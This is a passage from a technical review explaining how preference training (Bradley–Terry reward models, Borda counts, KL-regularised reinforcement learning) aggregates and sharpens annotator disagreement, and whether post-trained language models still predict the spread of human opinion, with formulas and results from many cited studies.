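or 86% of questions. The theorem about the average doesn't apply here, because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. In the experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert knowledge of as little as 1% of the total. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, and it improved the more strictly the experts kept to what they knew.

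AI companies arrange something like this when they hire physicians for medical questions, and OpenAI did so on a small scale by telling InstructGPT's annotators to skip subjects they didn't know. Web text probably has some of the same selection, since lawyers presumably write more about law than other people do. But selection can correct a layperson's misconception only if the specialists don't share it, because otherwise nobody in the data has the better answer.

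Generalisation means combining facts that no single expert knows together. For example, one expert may know who wrote a book and another may know where that writer was born, but neither can say where the book's author was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on the experts' separate facts, along with 80,000 combined facts that some expert did know. On combinations that no expert knew, the model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing from simple associations. Varying the wording of the training texts raised this to 37%. Letting the model name the intermediate fact before answering raised it to over 60%, although Abreu and colleagues point out that each step then only requires finding the expert who knows it.

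Generalisation is the only one of the three that gives answers none of the experts could have given, and it was also the least reliable. The experiments show that imitation alone can produce all three under controlled conditions, but not how much of this happens in a commercial assistant. Every question tested also had a known answer. When experts still disagree about a question, a model may have no way to tell whether the majority is right.

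### Estimating what a group thinks

A model might also be better than an annotator at a different task, predicting what a group thinks on average. This doesn't require the model to know more about the world than the group does. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, argue that for this task we should compare people and models on equal terms, as estimators of the group's average.

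Let m be the group's true mean, for example the share of women who would find a certain comment toxic. Each estimate of it consists of

estimate = m + b + e

where b is the bias and e is an error that varies from one estimate to the next. It averages zero and has variance V, and the errors of any two estimates have correlation ρ. Averaging k estimates leaves b unchanged. The variance of the averaged error is a sum over all k² pairs of errors, divided by k². In k of these pairs an error meets itself and contributes V, and in the other k(k − 1) it meets a different error and contributes ρV:

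[kV + k(k − 1)ρV] / k² = ρV + (1 − ρ)V / k

Adding the squared bias gives the mean squared error of the average:

error = b² + ρV + (1 − ρ)V / k

Only the last term, the reducible variance, shrinks as k grows. The middle term, the correlation floor, remains however many estimates one collects, because errors shared by people or models don't cancel out.

Suppose that 80% of a group would call a comment toxic, and that a model's estimates of this share have a bias of 0.15 and a variance of 0.01. The mean squared error of a single estimate is then 0.15² + 0.01 = 0.0325. We could instead ask randomly chosen members of the group for their own opinion, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Their answers would be unbiased and uncorrelated, but each would have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Averaging five answers gives an error of 0.16 / 5 = 0.032, so a model that is off by 15 percentage points on average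 can be about as accurate as a panel of five people.

A panel of 50 would have an error of 0.0032, a tenth of the model's. Asking the model repeatedly can't close that gap, because its squared bias alone is 0.0225, which is more than the error of a panel of eight. The number of people the model can match also depends on how divided the group is. The same model would be as accurate as almost eight people if opinion were split evenly, but only one or two if 95% agreed. When specialists nearly all agree, asking one or two of them may work as well as using the model.

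Amin and colleagues tested their argument on 120 online comments. On average, over 50 American women, over 50 American men and about 15 non-binary people had said whether they found each comment toxic. Other people and several language models estimated what percentage of each group would find it toxic. For the female group, a single estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own opinions. The models were also more accurate than individual people making the same estimates. Those people tended to underestimate how many would find a comment toxic, and their estimates varied more than the models' did.

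These models had never seen the raters' labels, so they were drawing on whatever they had learned about people in general rather than imitating the raters. The prompt also asked for a percentage, so a user who only asks an assistant whether a comment is toxic might not get the same benefit.

Two other studies broadly agree. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), GPT-5's ratings correlated better with the group mean than those of 29 of the 36 human raters, and about as well as the average of two randomly chosen people's ratings. Two is fewer people than in the toxicity experiment, but correlation ignores a constant bias, so the figures measure different things.

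Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, had American participants rate how appropriate 555 everyday situations were, such as laughing at a job interview, on a scale from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's predictions of the average ratings were off by 0.68 points on average, which was closer than any of the 555 participants' own ratings. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each came closer than at least 96% of participants. The comparison favours the models somewhat, because they were predicting an average while the participants gave their own views. A participant who saw nothing wrong with singing on a bus could still have known what others think of it.

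The models also shared some large errors. Participants gave reading in church an average rating of 6.43, perhaps because they thought of hymn books and scripture. GPT-4.5 predicted 2.73, and the predictions of two of the other three models were also too low. Across all situations, the correlations between models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60 and averaged about 0.5. By the formula above, averaging any number of such models would remove at most about half of the variance in their errors. This fits the toxicity experiment, where combining models from different companies helped only modestly and often did worse than the best single model.

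None of the people in the toxicity and social-norms studies were experts. The toxicity raters were crowdworkers, and the studies covered topics that almost everybody has an opinion on and that people have written a great deal about. A model may know much less about what cardiologists think of a new treatment. Amin and colleagues warn against extending their result to moral or policy questions without testing it there.

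### Narrow groups, explicit reasoning and post-training

Experts are a narrow group, and the models did worse on some of the narrower groups. Amin and colleagues used a second dataset of chatbot conversations, each judged for safety by over 100 people. All 16 models became less accurate as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, and then to college-educated Black and Latino women. A smaller group also has fewer raters, which makes its measured average noisier, so some of the loss of accuracy may not come from the models. But for several models, the error fell when the target narrowed from Generation Z to Generation Z men, and then to those men with no more than a high-school education. A model's accuracy for a group probably depends more on how much the group appears in its training text than on the size of the group.

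A model can also predict a group's average rating closely without capturing what is distinctive about the group. The researchers tested for this by comparing predicted and actual differences between two groups' ratings of the same comment. For men and non-binary people, human in-group estimates of the difference had a correlation of 0.31 with the actual difference. The correlation stayed below 0.08 for several models, including a version of GPT-5.1 set to reason at length. These models predicted well how toxic people in general find a comment, but they showed almost no ability to predict where these two groups would differ. Similarly, a model might estimate doctors' average judgement fairly well by predicting what educated people think, but miss the points on which medical training makes a difference.

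In these experiments, having a model reason before it answered often made its estimates worse. One comment included the phrase "men are trash". Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not the target because they are not men, and it estimated that 42% of them would find the comment toxic. The true figure was 89%. Amin and colleagues call this criterion drift, meaning that the model stops estimating how people would react and starts applying its own definition of toxicity.

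In the cases inspected, reasoning lowered the estimates. This helped a smaller Qwen model, which had put the average at 79% when the actual figure was 63%, but it made models that were already too low less accurate. An assistant that reasons its way to a factually better answer may move further from what the panel would say.

Amin and colleagues also compared two models before and after post-training. The figures are for the female group, and 1 means 100% of the group.

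| | Average bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, base model | 0.009 | 0.033 |
| Gemma 3 12B, after post-training | 0.098 | 0.001 |
| Ministral 3 14B, base model | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| Ministral 3 14B, after post-training | 0.092 | 0.0005 |

Post-training made the estimates much more consistent but also more biased. For a single answer, the post-trained models had the lower total error. When many answers are averaged, the base model may do better. If Gemma's bias were the same on every comment, the average of ten independent answers from the base model would have an error of about 0.003, while the post-trained model's error would be about 0.010 however many answers were averaged. These figures are rough, because biases that differ between comments would add to both.

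Consistent answers from an assistant are therefore a poor sign that it is close to the group's average. Amin and colleagues suspect that safety training taught the models to err on the side of calling comments toxic, but their comparison can't separate this from the other effects of post-training.

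## The view that preference training distorts the average

Learning from comparisons may have caused some of the bias that Amin and colleagues found after post-training, because neither of its stages simply averages the annotators' judgements. The reward model combines their choices by a voting rule that can rank the majority's favourite answer second. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give the highest-scoring answer almost every time, even when its lead in the scores is modest.

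### How a reward model adds up votes

The Bradley–Terry model treats annotators' disagreements as noise around a shared view. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, asked what happens when choices also depend on something missing from the reward model's input, which they call hidden context. Hidden context could be the annotator's profession, values, mood or instructions.

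They proved that the reward model then ranks answers by their Borda count, which is how often an answer wins against a randomly chosen alternative. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of answers is compared equally often, and that the model can give each answer any score. In their 2026 review of the theory, Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

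The proof is short. Training raises an answer's score if the answer wins more often in the data than the score predicts, and lowers it if the answer wins less often. It settles when, for every answer,

average predicted win rate = average actual win rate

A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must end up in the same order as the actual win rates.

Suppose 60% of a panel ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% ranks them B, C, A. An answer gets two points from each person who puts it first and one from each who puts it second, so the average points are:

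A: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2

B: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4

C: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to this panel gives scores of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, so B ranks first even though 60% of the panel put A first. These scores imply that 42% of the panel prefers A to B, when the true figure is 60%. The fit is a compromise, because no three scores can reproduce all the panel's choices at once.

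One can defend B as the better summary of the panel, since nobody ranks it last and 40% rank A last. As Halpern and colleagues explain, Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, and its critics object that this helps bland answers. But B is not the panel mode, so an assistant trained to prefer it doesn't give the answer most of its annotators would have chosen.

The result also depends on which other answers are in the comparison. If annotators had compared only A and B, A would have won. Suppose C is a clumsy paraphrase of B. The panel then splits 60 to 40 between two ideas, and the less popular one wins because it appears twice. This could easily happen, since language models often produce several versions of the same answer. The review describes a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but the developer has to decide what counts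 as similar.

If developers first reduce the votes on each pair to a majority label, A gets the highest score, because it beats both B and C by 60 to 40. Voting theorists call this the Copeland rule. Whether the assistant learns to prefer A or B therefore depends on a data preparation step that its users are unlikely to know about.

Real reward models are also limited because they must score every answer with the same set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model can rank two answers the wrong way round even when every annotator agrees on the right order. This can happen when getting that pair wrong lets the model fit many other comparisons better.

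### When the ranking matches average utility

Suppose each annotator could rate an answer with a number, its utility. A natural way to combine the annotators' views would be to average these numbers. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Borda count ranks answers in the same order as average utility if the hidden context adds only random noise to each answer's utility. The noise must average zero, be independent across answers and follow the same distribution for all of them. Slips by tired or hurried annotators come close to meeting these conditions. Much of the disagreement in OpenAI's early summarisation project looked like random variation, so Borda count may have done little harm there.

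The two orders can differ when the hidden context matters much more for some answers than for others. In an example from the paper, a company trains an assistant that helps American students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from poor families. If 80% of students lose 1 point of utility from reading about it and 20% gain 20 points, mentioning the grant raises average utility by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points. But 80% of students prefer the answer without it, so the assistant learns to leave it out. A panel of doctors could produce the same result if two in ten thought a warning vital and the rest thought it slightly tedious.

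Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, because a comparison doesn't record how much better one answer is. A panel with no preference and a panel split evenly between strong, opposing preferences both produce a 50–50 vote. According to Halpern and colleagues, slightly richer data could help, such as two comparisons from each annotator, a choice of the best of three answers, or the time an annotator takes to decide.

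The review also reports that, in the worst case, the average utility of the answer standard training favours can fall short of the best available by a factor that grows at least in proportion to η, a measure of how reliably annotators choose the answer they value more. More reliable annotators therefore make the worst case worse. Someone who always picks the answer they value more makes the same choice whether they care a little or a lot, so their choices don't show how strongly they prefer it.

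An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback limits the factor to about η/2, and no method that gets one comparison from each annotator can guarantee better. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in a head-to-head vote. In the example, A beats both rivals, so it would always give A. It mixes answers only when majority preferences form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. It therefore wouldn't reproduce a 60/40 split either.

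### How a small majority takes nearly everything

Let π(y) be the assistant's probability of giving answer y, and π₀(y) the starting model's. Reinforcement learning looks for the probabilities that maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

where the second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. The gain from adding probability, r(y) − β ln[π(y) / π₀(y)] − β, must therefore be the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

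π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If there are two answers and a share p of annotators prefers A, the Bradley–Terry score gap is ln[p / (1 − p)]. Substituting this gives

π(A) / π(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

The training thus raises the panel's odds to the power 1/β. According to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. If the panel splits 60/40, its odds are 1.5. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that favours neither answer, training raises those odds to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the assistant gives the majority's answer about 98% of the time.

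| Annotators who prefer A | A's share of answers, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues extend the formula to more than two answers, if a single set of scores can describe all the panel's choices. Under that assumption, the panel of 60% "agree", 25% "uncertain" and 15% "disagree" from the first section would become 99.98% "agree". With a neutral starting model, the result is the same as sampling from the panel's distribution at temperature β, so preference training can build the low-temperature majority vote described in *Transcendence* into the model.

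Without the KL penalty, a model would always give the majority's answer, even if the majority were only 51%. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because the objective rewards giving the best answer rather than matching a distribution.

Researchers describe the penalty's role in ways that seem to conflict. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that it prevents collapse, and *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that the variety of answers kept declining without it. Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty for the loss of variety. The proof shows only that every answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. In the table, an answer that 20% of annotators prefer keeps a probability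 of about 0.0001% at β = 0.1, so a user would have to ask about a million times to see it once. The penalty preserves some variety, but at the usual settings far less than the annotators showed.

Raising β alone doesn't solve the problem, because the penalty also preserves the starting model's biases. Suppose the starting model gives A 10% of the time and B 90%, while 60% of annotators prefer A. Training raises A's share to 14% at β = 1 and to 87% at β = 0.1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that standard training matches the reward model's preferences when β is 1 and the starting model gives every answer the same probability, which no real language model does.

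Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the trained model almost entirely ignores a minority's preference. To see how likely this is, they generated pairs of answers with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting models very often gave almost all the probability in a pair to one answer, while the reward models' preferences were much more evenly spread. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible. A model's probability for an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a long answer can be far less likely than a short one for reasons unrelated to quality.

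The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion. Developers can stop earlier, which reduces the distortion but, as Xiao and colleagues note, doesn't change where training is heading. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists several other explanations for the loss of variety, including the models' architecture and a step in a common algorithm that limits the size of each update. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that maximising average reward is itself enough to concentrate a model on a few outcomes when many are about equally good. An assistant could therefore lose variety for reasons that have little to do with how its annotators voted.

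### Repairs to the reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed giving each answer a distribution of scores rather than a single score. They tested this on a public Anthropic dataset in which the hidden context was the annotators' instructions: some had been told to choose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on the helpfulness comparisons, and 77% when it was trained only on the harmlessness comparisons. Training on both together lowered the figure to 53%, which revealed the conflict even though the method had no record of which instruction each annotator had followed.

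They then tried the reward models on prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of comparison scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of the prompts. A distributional one did so on 32%, but on only 13% when the researchers judged each answer by the low end of its score distribution. Accuracy on ordinary questions was 66%, against 68% for the standard model. This may be a good way to avoid harm, but it penalises answers that annotators disagree about, so it wouldn't make an assistant's answers reflect a divided panel.

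Later work has tried to make the distributions more accurate. Comparisons alone can't determine both the average and the spread of an answer's scores, so *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds coarse labels such as "good", "normal" and "bad". *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) compared predicted distributions with repeated human ratings of the same answers. Its model predicted distributions with several peaks more often for answers on which annotators disagreed more.

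Another approach is to remove the ambiguity that divides annotators. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, note that annotators typically agree on only about 65% of comparisons, and that the best answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor is asking. They propose stating such context explicitly and then predicting the preference given that context. Their fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters did this better than GPT-4 on the datasets they tested. This should help when a missing fact explains the disagreement, but not when two cardiologists who have all the facts still disagree about the same patient.

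Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward models and weight them to match how annotators divide between answers. If annotators split 60/40, models with 60% of the weight should prefer the majority's answer and the rest the other. They then use each reward model to train a separate assistant, and the system can pick an assistant at random in proportion to the weights. Its answers preserve the annotators' split even if each assistant always gives only one of the answers.

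On four datasets, two to four such reward models matched the split among annotators better than any single model that always predicts the majority preference. That is a fairly weak baseline, since an ordinary Bradley–Terry model also predicts a split. The more important advantage is that the disagreement remains after reinforcement learning. The researchers add that on highly contested issues an assistant perhaps shouldn't mirror the population at all, and that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

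### Repairs to reinforcement learning

Xiao and colleagues instead replace the penalty with a bonus for variety, in a method called preference matching. The bonus is sized so that the optimal probability of an answer, π(y), is proportional to e^(r(y)), where r(y) is the answer's reward. A 60/40 preference in the reward model should then stay 60/40 in the assistant. On its own, this bonus made it hard to generate natural language, so they kept the pull towards the starting model for answers to which that model gave a very low probability.

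They measured success by the KL divergence between the assistant's preferences and the reward model's, where 0 is a perfect match. For Llama-2-7B the divergence fell from 2.23 with standard training to 1.57, and for OPT-1.3B from 1.16 to 0.68. The mismatch shrank but remained substantial. A drawback was that, in a Llama run with β = 0.1, the version with the lowest divergence wrote answers almost twice as long as those from standard training, and its text was somewhat less predictable token by token. The comparison is with the reward model rather than with people, so an assistant that matched the reward model perfectly would still reproduce any error in how the reward model had added up the votes.

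Slocum and colleagues make the control of variety separate. The KL penalty does two jobs at once, since it rewards varied answers and also keeps the model close to its starting point. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the first job its own setting, α. For two answers the optimum becomes

π(A) / π(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)]^(β/α) × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/α)

Setting α = 1 leaves the panel's odds unchanged, and a small β reduces the starting model's influence. In the earlier case, where the starting model gave A only 10% of the time, a model trained with α = 1 and β = 0.1 would give A 55% of the time, close to the panel's 60%.

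In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, this method produced more varied answers than standard training, with less loss of quality than raising the temperature, which soon led to gibberish. It also reduced overconfidence on multiple-choice questions with little change in accuracy. But the best results came from settings between standard training and α = 1. Full proportionality made the answers worse, so a developer who wants the best possible assistant has a reason not to reproduce the panel's shares.

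### When there is a right answer

Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise may be part of the reason. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in one of their training datasets, and researchers think much of this was random error. If so, giving extra weight to the majority removes mistakes, as a vote does.

The main reply to the charge of distortion is that exaggerating the majority view can make an assistant more useful. Suppose 60% of a large panel says that a drug lowers mortality, and the experts' mistakes are independent. The majority is then almost certainly right, so an assistant that says yes 98% of the time is much more useful than one that copies the split and tells 40% of its users the opposite. Independent mistakes also come close to meeting the condition under which Borda count and average utility agree, so neither stage of training has to do harm on such questions.

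But the formula for the trained model depends only on the share p, not on why the experts disagree. A 60/40 split becomes 98/2 whether it comes from careless mistakes, two schools of thought, or a misconception that 60% of the experts share. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites evidence that majority labels make this worse. The sharpening that improves answers about the drug would therefore also hide a real division over, say, how to weigh its benefits against its side effects.

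Sharpening can leave a model's answers with little variety even when a program checks them and no opinions are involved. If every correct solution earns the same reward, the formula keeps the ratio between the probabilities of any two of them the same as in the starting model. If the starting model uses one correct method 99 times as often as another, the trained model will too. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this is true however weak the penalty is. Their remedy raises the reward for good answers that the starting model rarely gives, and in their experiments it increased variety without reducing quality.

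The lost variety matters more when the user can check several attempts. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) reports that training on checkable answers often raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds but lowers the chance that at least one of several does. Slocum and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained on preferences and tested on mathematics. Standard training did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest school-level problems, with 128 attempts at each, Soft Preference Learning did 10% better because the standard model kept repeating the same solutions.

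## Does the spread of human answers survive training?

If standard preference training turns a 60/40 split into 98/2, as the formula in the previous section implies, an assistant's answers should vary much less than people's do. Researchers can check this on open models by comparing the assistant with the base model it was made from, when the developer has published both. In most of these comparisons the spread shrinks, but an assistant can often describe a division of opinion that its own answers don't show.

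### Base models and assistants as predictors of human choices

The largest comparison uses Psych-201, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. Psych-201 is a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments, with 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions. In one experiment, participants saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key if the string was a word and another if it wasn't. The models had to predict each response from everything before it in the transcript.

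Binz and colleagues scored the predictions by negative log-likelihood, which is −ln of the probability a model gave to the participant's actual response, averaged over responses. Lower is better, and the measure punishes a model for being too sure. Suppose 60% of participants choose A and 40% choose B. A model that gives A a probability of 60% scores

−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) = 0.67

while a model that gives A 98% scores 1.58, although both consider A the likelier choice.

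In almost every direct comparison within the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, the base model predicted people better than its post-trained version. The average gap, in standard deviations (Cohen's d), was 0.11 for models tuned to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models extended to handle images. By the usual convention, even 0.2 is a small effect. But the gap for instruction-tuned models grew with each generation of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models also improved over this period, so the widening gap doesn't mean newer assistants predict people worse than older ones.

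Sharpening alone would produce a gap like this, but it can't be the whole cause. A model that only became more certain would still favour the same answer, so its top answer would match the participant's choice just as often as before. In the example above, both models would match it 60% of the time. On the experiments with discrete choices, the post-trained models matched participants less often than the base models did, so post-training must also have changed which answer they favoured. The gap was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's rules of thumb and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. If so, becoming less like people is partly an improvement, at least for a user who wants the right answer rather than the typical one.

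Adding the participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire answers to the prompt didn't help; it changed the fit by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. Fine-tuning on human behaviour improved the fit. Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on an earlier and smaller collection of such experiments, predicted people's behaviour better than its base model by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks it had not seen. Whether post-training makes a model less like people therefore depends on what the developer trains it to do.

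Post-trained models also predict people better in some settings. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated games. The base model's probabilities correlated better with the decisions in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In games played only once, however, the post-trained model was the better predictor about four times as often as the base model, and in choices between lotteries about twice as often. It also predicted better in the first round of the repeated games, before either player had anything to retaliate for. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model towards what people should do according to theory, which is a good guide to what they actually do only in simple situations.

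Different measures may explain why the lottery result seems to contradict Binz and colleagues, who found a loss in every type of experiment, including risky choice. For the lotteries, Shapira and colleagues correlated each model's probability with the share of participants who chose a gamble. A model can exaggerate every majority and still correlate well, but Binz and colleagues used negative log-likelihood, which penalises such exaggeration.

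How much people agree also matters. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of human answers, from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas, and scores how well models predict the distribution of answers to each question. A score of 100 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than giving every option an equal share. The paper measures disagreement by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everybody gives the same answer and 1 when the answers are spread evenly over the options.

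Across 13 pairs of models, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, beyond which post-training lowered the score. On a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.8 is a split of about 76 to 24. The 60/25/15 panel from the first section has an entropy of 0.85, just above the point where post-training starts to lower the score.

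Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to two opposing effects. Post-training narrowed the models' predictions, which lowered scores by 1.74 points on average, but other changes, probably better instruction-following, raised them by 6.46. They also read off the probability of each option for base models but asked post-trained models to state the percentages, a difference that matters a great deal.

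### Emulation and estimation

Researchers can get an answer distribution from a model in two ways. In emulation, the model answers many times as an individual would, and the researcher counts the answers. In estimation, the researcher asks the model directly what share of the group would choose each option. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emulate or Estimate?* that earlier studies reached conflicting results partly because they treated the two as the same task.

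They tested both on 59 questions about economic inequality from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey. Each question had four possible answers. The models had to match the answers of the public as a whole and of six groups: Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, Protestants and people with high incomes. For emulation, each model gave 100 free-text answers per question, and another language model sorted them into the four options. The sorting model agreed with a human annotator on 74% of a sample, so sorting errors add some noise to the emulation results.

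The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers, where 0 is a perfect match.

| | Emulation | Estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.263 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.278 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.185 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | 0.142 |
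| A quarter for every option | 0.271 | 0.271 |

Post-training made emulation much worse in all three pairs. The post-trained models' simulated answers were further from the public's than a guess of 25% for each option, even though the researchers had raised the temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety. Estimation improved in two pairs and got slightly worse in the smallest. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest error, 0.142, but about 14% of its predicted answers would still have to move to another option to match the public's.

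The base models were better emulators, but on this measure they barely beat equal shares. They did better when Grief-Albert and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which counts an answer one step away on the scale as a smaller mistake than one three steps away. By that measure, the base models beat equal shares in 20 of 21 cases, so their misplaced answers tended to be close to the right ones.

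The models also distorted the differences between groups. When base models answered as members of groups such as Democrats or Protestants, the groups' answers differed about 70% as much as they do in reality. When post-trained models did the same, the answers differed about twice as much as in reality, and the models were less accurate about which groups give similar answers. A post-trained model playing a very conservative American apparently gives the stereotypical conservative answer nearly every time. For the same reason, an assistant asked to answer first as a surgeon and then as an oncologist might exaggerate the disagreement between the two specialties.

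A model can state a distribution and yet fail to reproduce it when emulating panel members. With the 60/25/15 panel, each emulated answer is a separate request, and the model has no record of its other 99 answers. To reproduce the split, it would have to say "agree" at random 60% of the time. But it has been trained to give the best single answer, and if the task is to answer as a typical member of the panel, that is "agree" every time. In estimation, the best single answer is "60%, 25% and 15%". The sharpening that distorts the emulated split therefore does no harm in estimation, and may even help by making the model state its best estimate more reliably.

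Grief-Albert and colleagues mention a related explanation: post-training gives the model a fixed character, the helpful assistant, who then has to play someone else. They point out that their results don't distinguish this from a simpler loss of randomness. They also couldn't test emulation in the most advanced models, because companies don't release the base versions.

### Predicting where annotators disagree

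The same distinction matters when a model replaces annotators, because a developer may want to know which items people would disagree about. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on hate speech, emotions in online comments, and preferences between chatbot answers, with models of 8 to 671 billion parameters. Asking a model for the share of annotators who would say yes almost always predicted disagreement better than sampling ten answers. On the items that divided annotators most, the stated share was closer to the real one in 98% of comparisons. But sampling was usually better at predicting the majority label, so a company that checks its model only against majority labels could choose the method worse at detecting disagreement.

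The effect of reasoning depended on how the model had learned to reason. Models trained with human feedback predicted divided opinion better when prompted to reason step by step. DeepSeek's R1 models, which learned long reasoning from problems with checkable answers, did worse on divided items than models of the same size trained with human feedback, and forcing them to reason for longer rarely helped. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which the two kinds of model made different predictions. In 85% of them, the R1-style model treated all annotators as applying the guidelines in the same way, while the other model took people's different backgrounds into account. This resembles the criterion drift that Amin and colleagues found in the toxicity experiment.

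None of these models did well on the hardest items, which Ni and colleagues had chosen so that between a third and half of the annotators were in the minority. Always answering "50%" on these items would have been off by at most 17 percentage points. The language models' average errors ranged from 19 to 29 points, so they had mostly failed to predict that people were divided.

Two much smaller models, fine-tuned on thousands of items with several human labels each, often did better, but their scores also need careful interpretation. On preferences between chatbot answers, one was off by only 9 points on the divided items, but on a random sample its predictions of disagreement had almost no correlation with how much annotators actually disagreed. It had probably learned to predict near 50% for everything. The best large model reached a correlation of only 0.23. So for the kind of judgement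 that developers use to train assistants, no model in the study could reliably predict which comparisons would divide people.

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail what is missing. The study used 2,000 Reddit comments to which three to five people had each assigned emotions from a list of 28. Four language models each labelled every comment 40 times at various temperatures. With a second dataset, this came to 640,000 responses. The researchers compared the human and model distributions by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common.

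| | Divergence from human labels | Correlation between human and model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| RoBERTa, a small model fine-tuned on human labels | 0.30 | 0.47 |

The models did best on emotions that a comment usually names outright, such as love and gratitude, and worst on those a reader has to infer, such as approval. They were only slightly more uncertain about comments that people were uncertain about. Some of the divergence arises because three to five labels only roughly show what a larger group would say, but this affects RoBERTa's results too.

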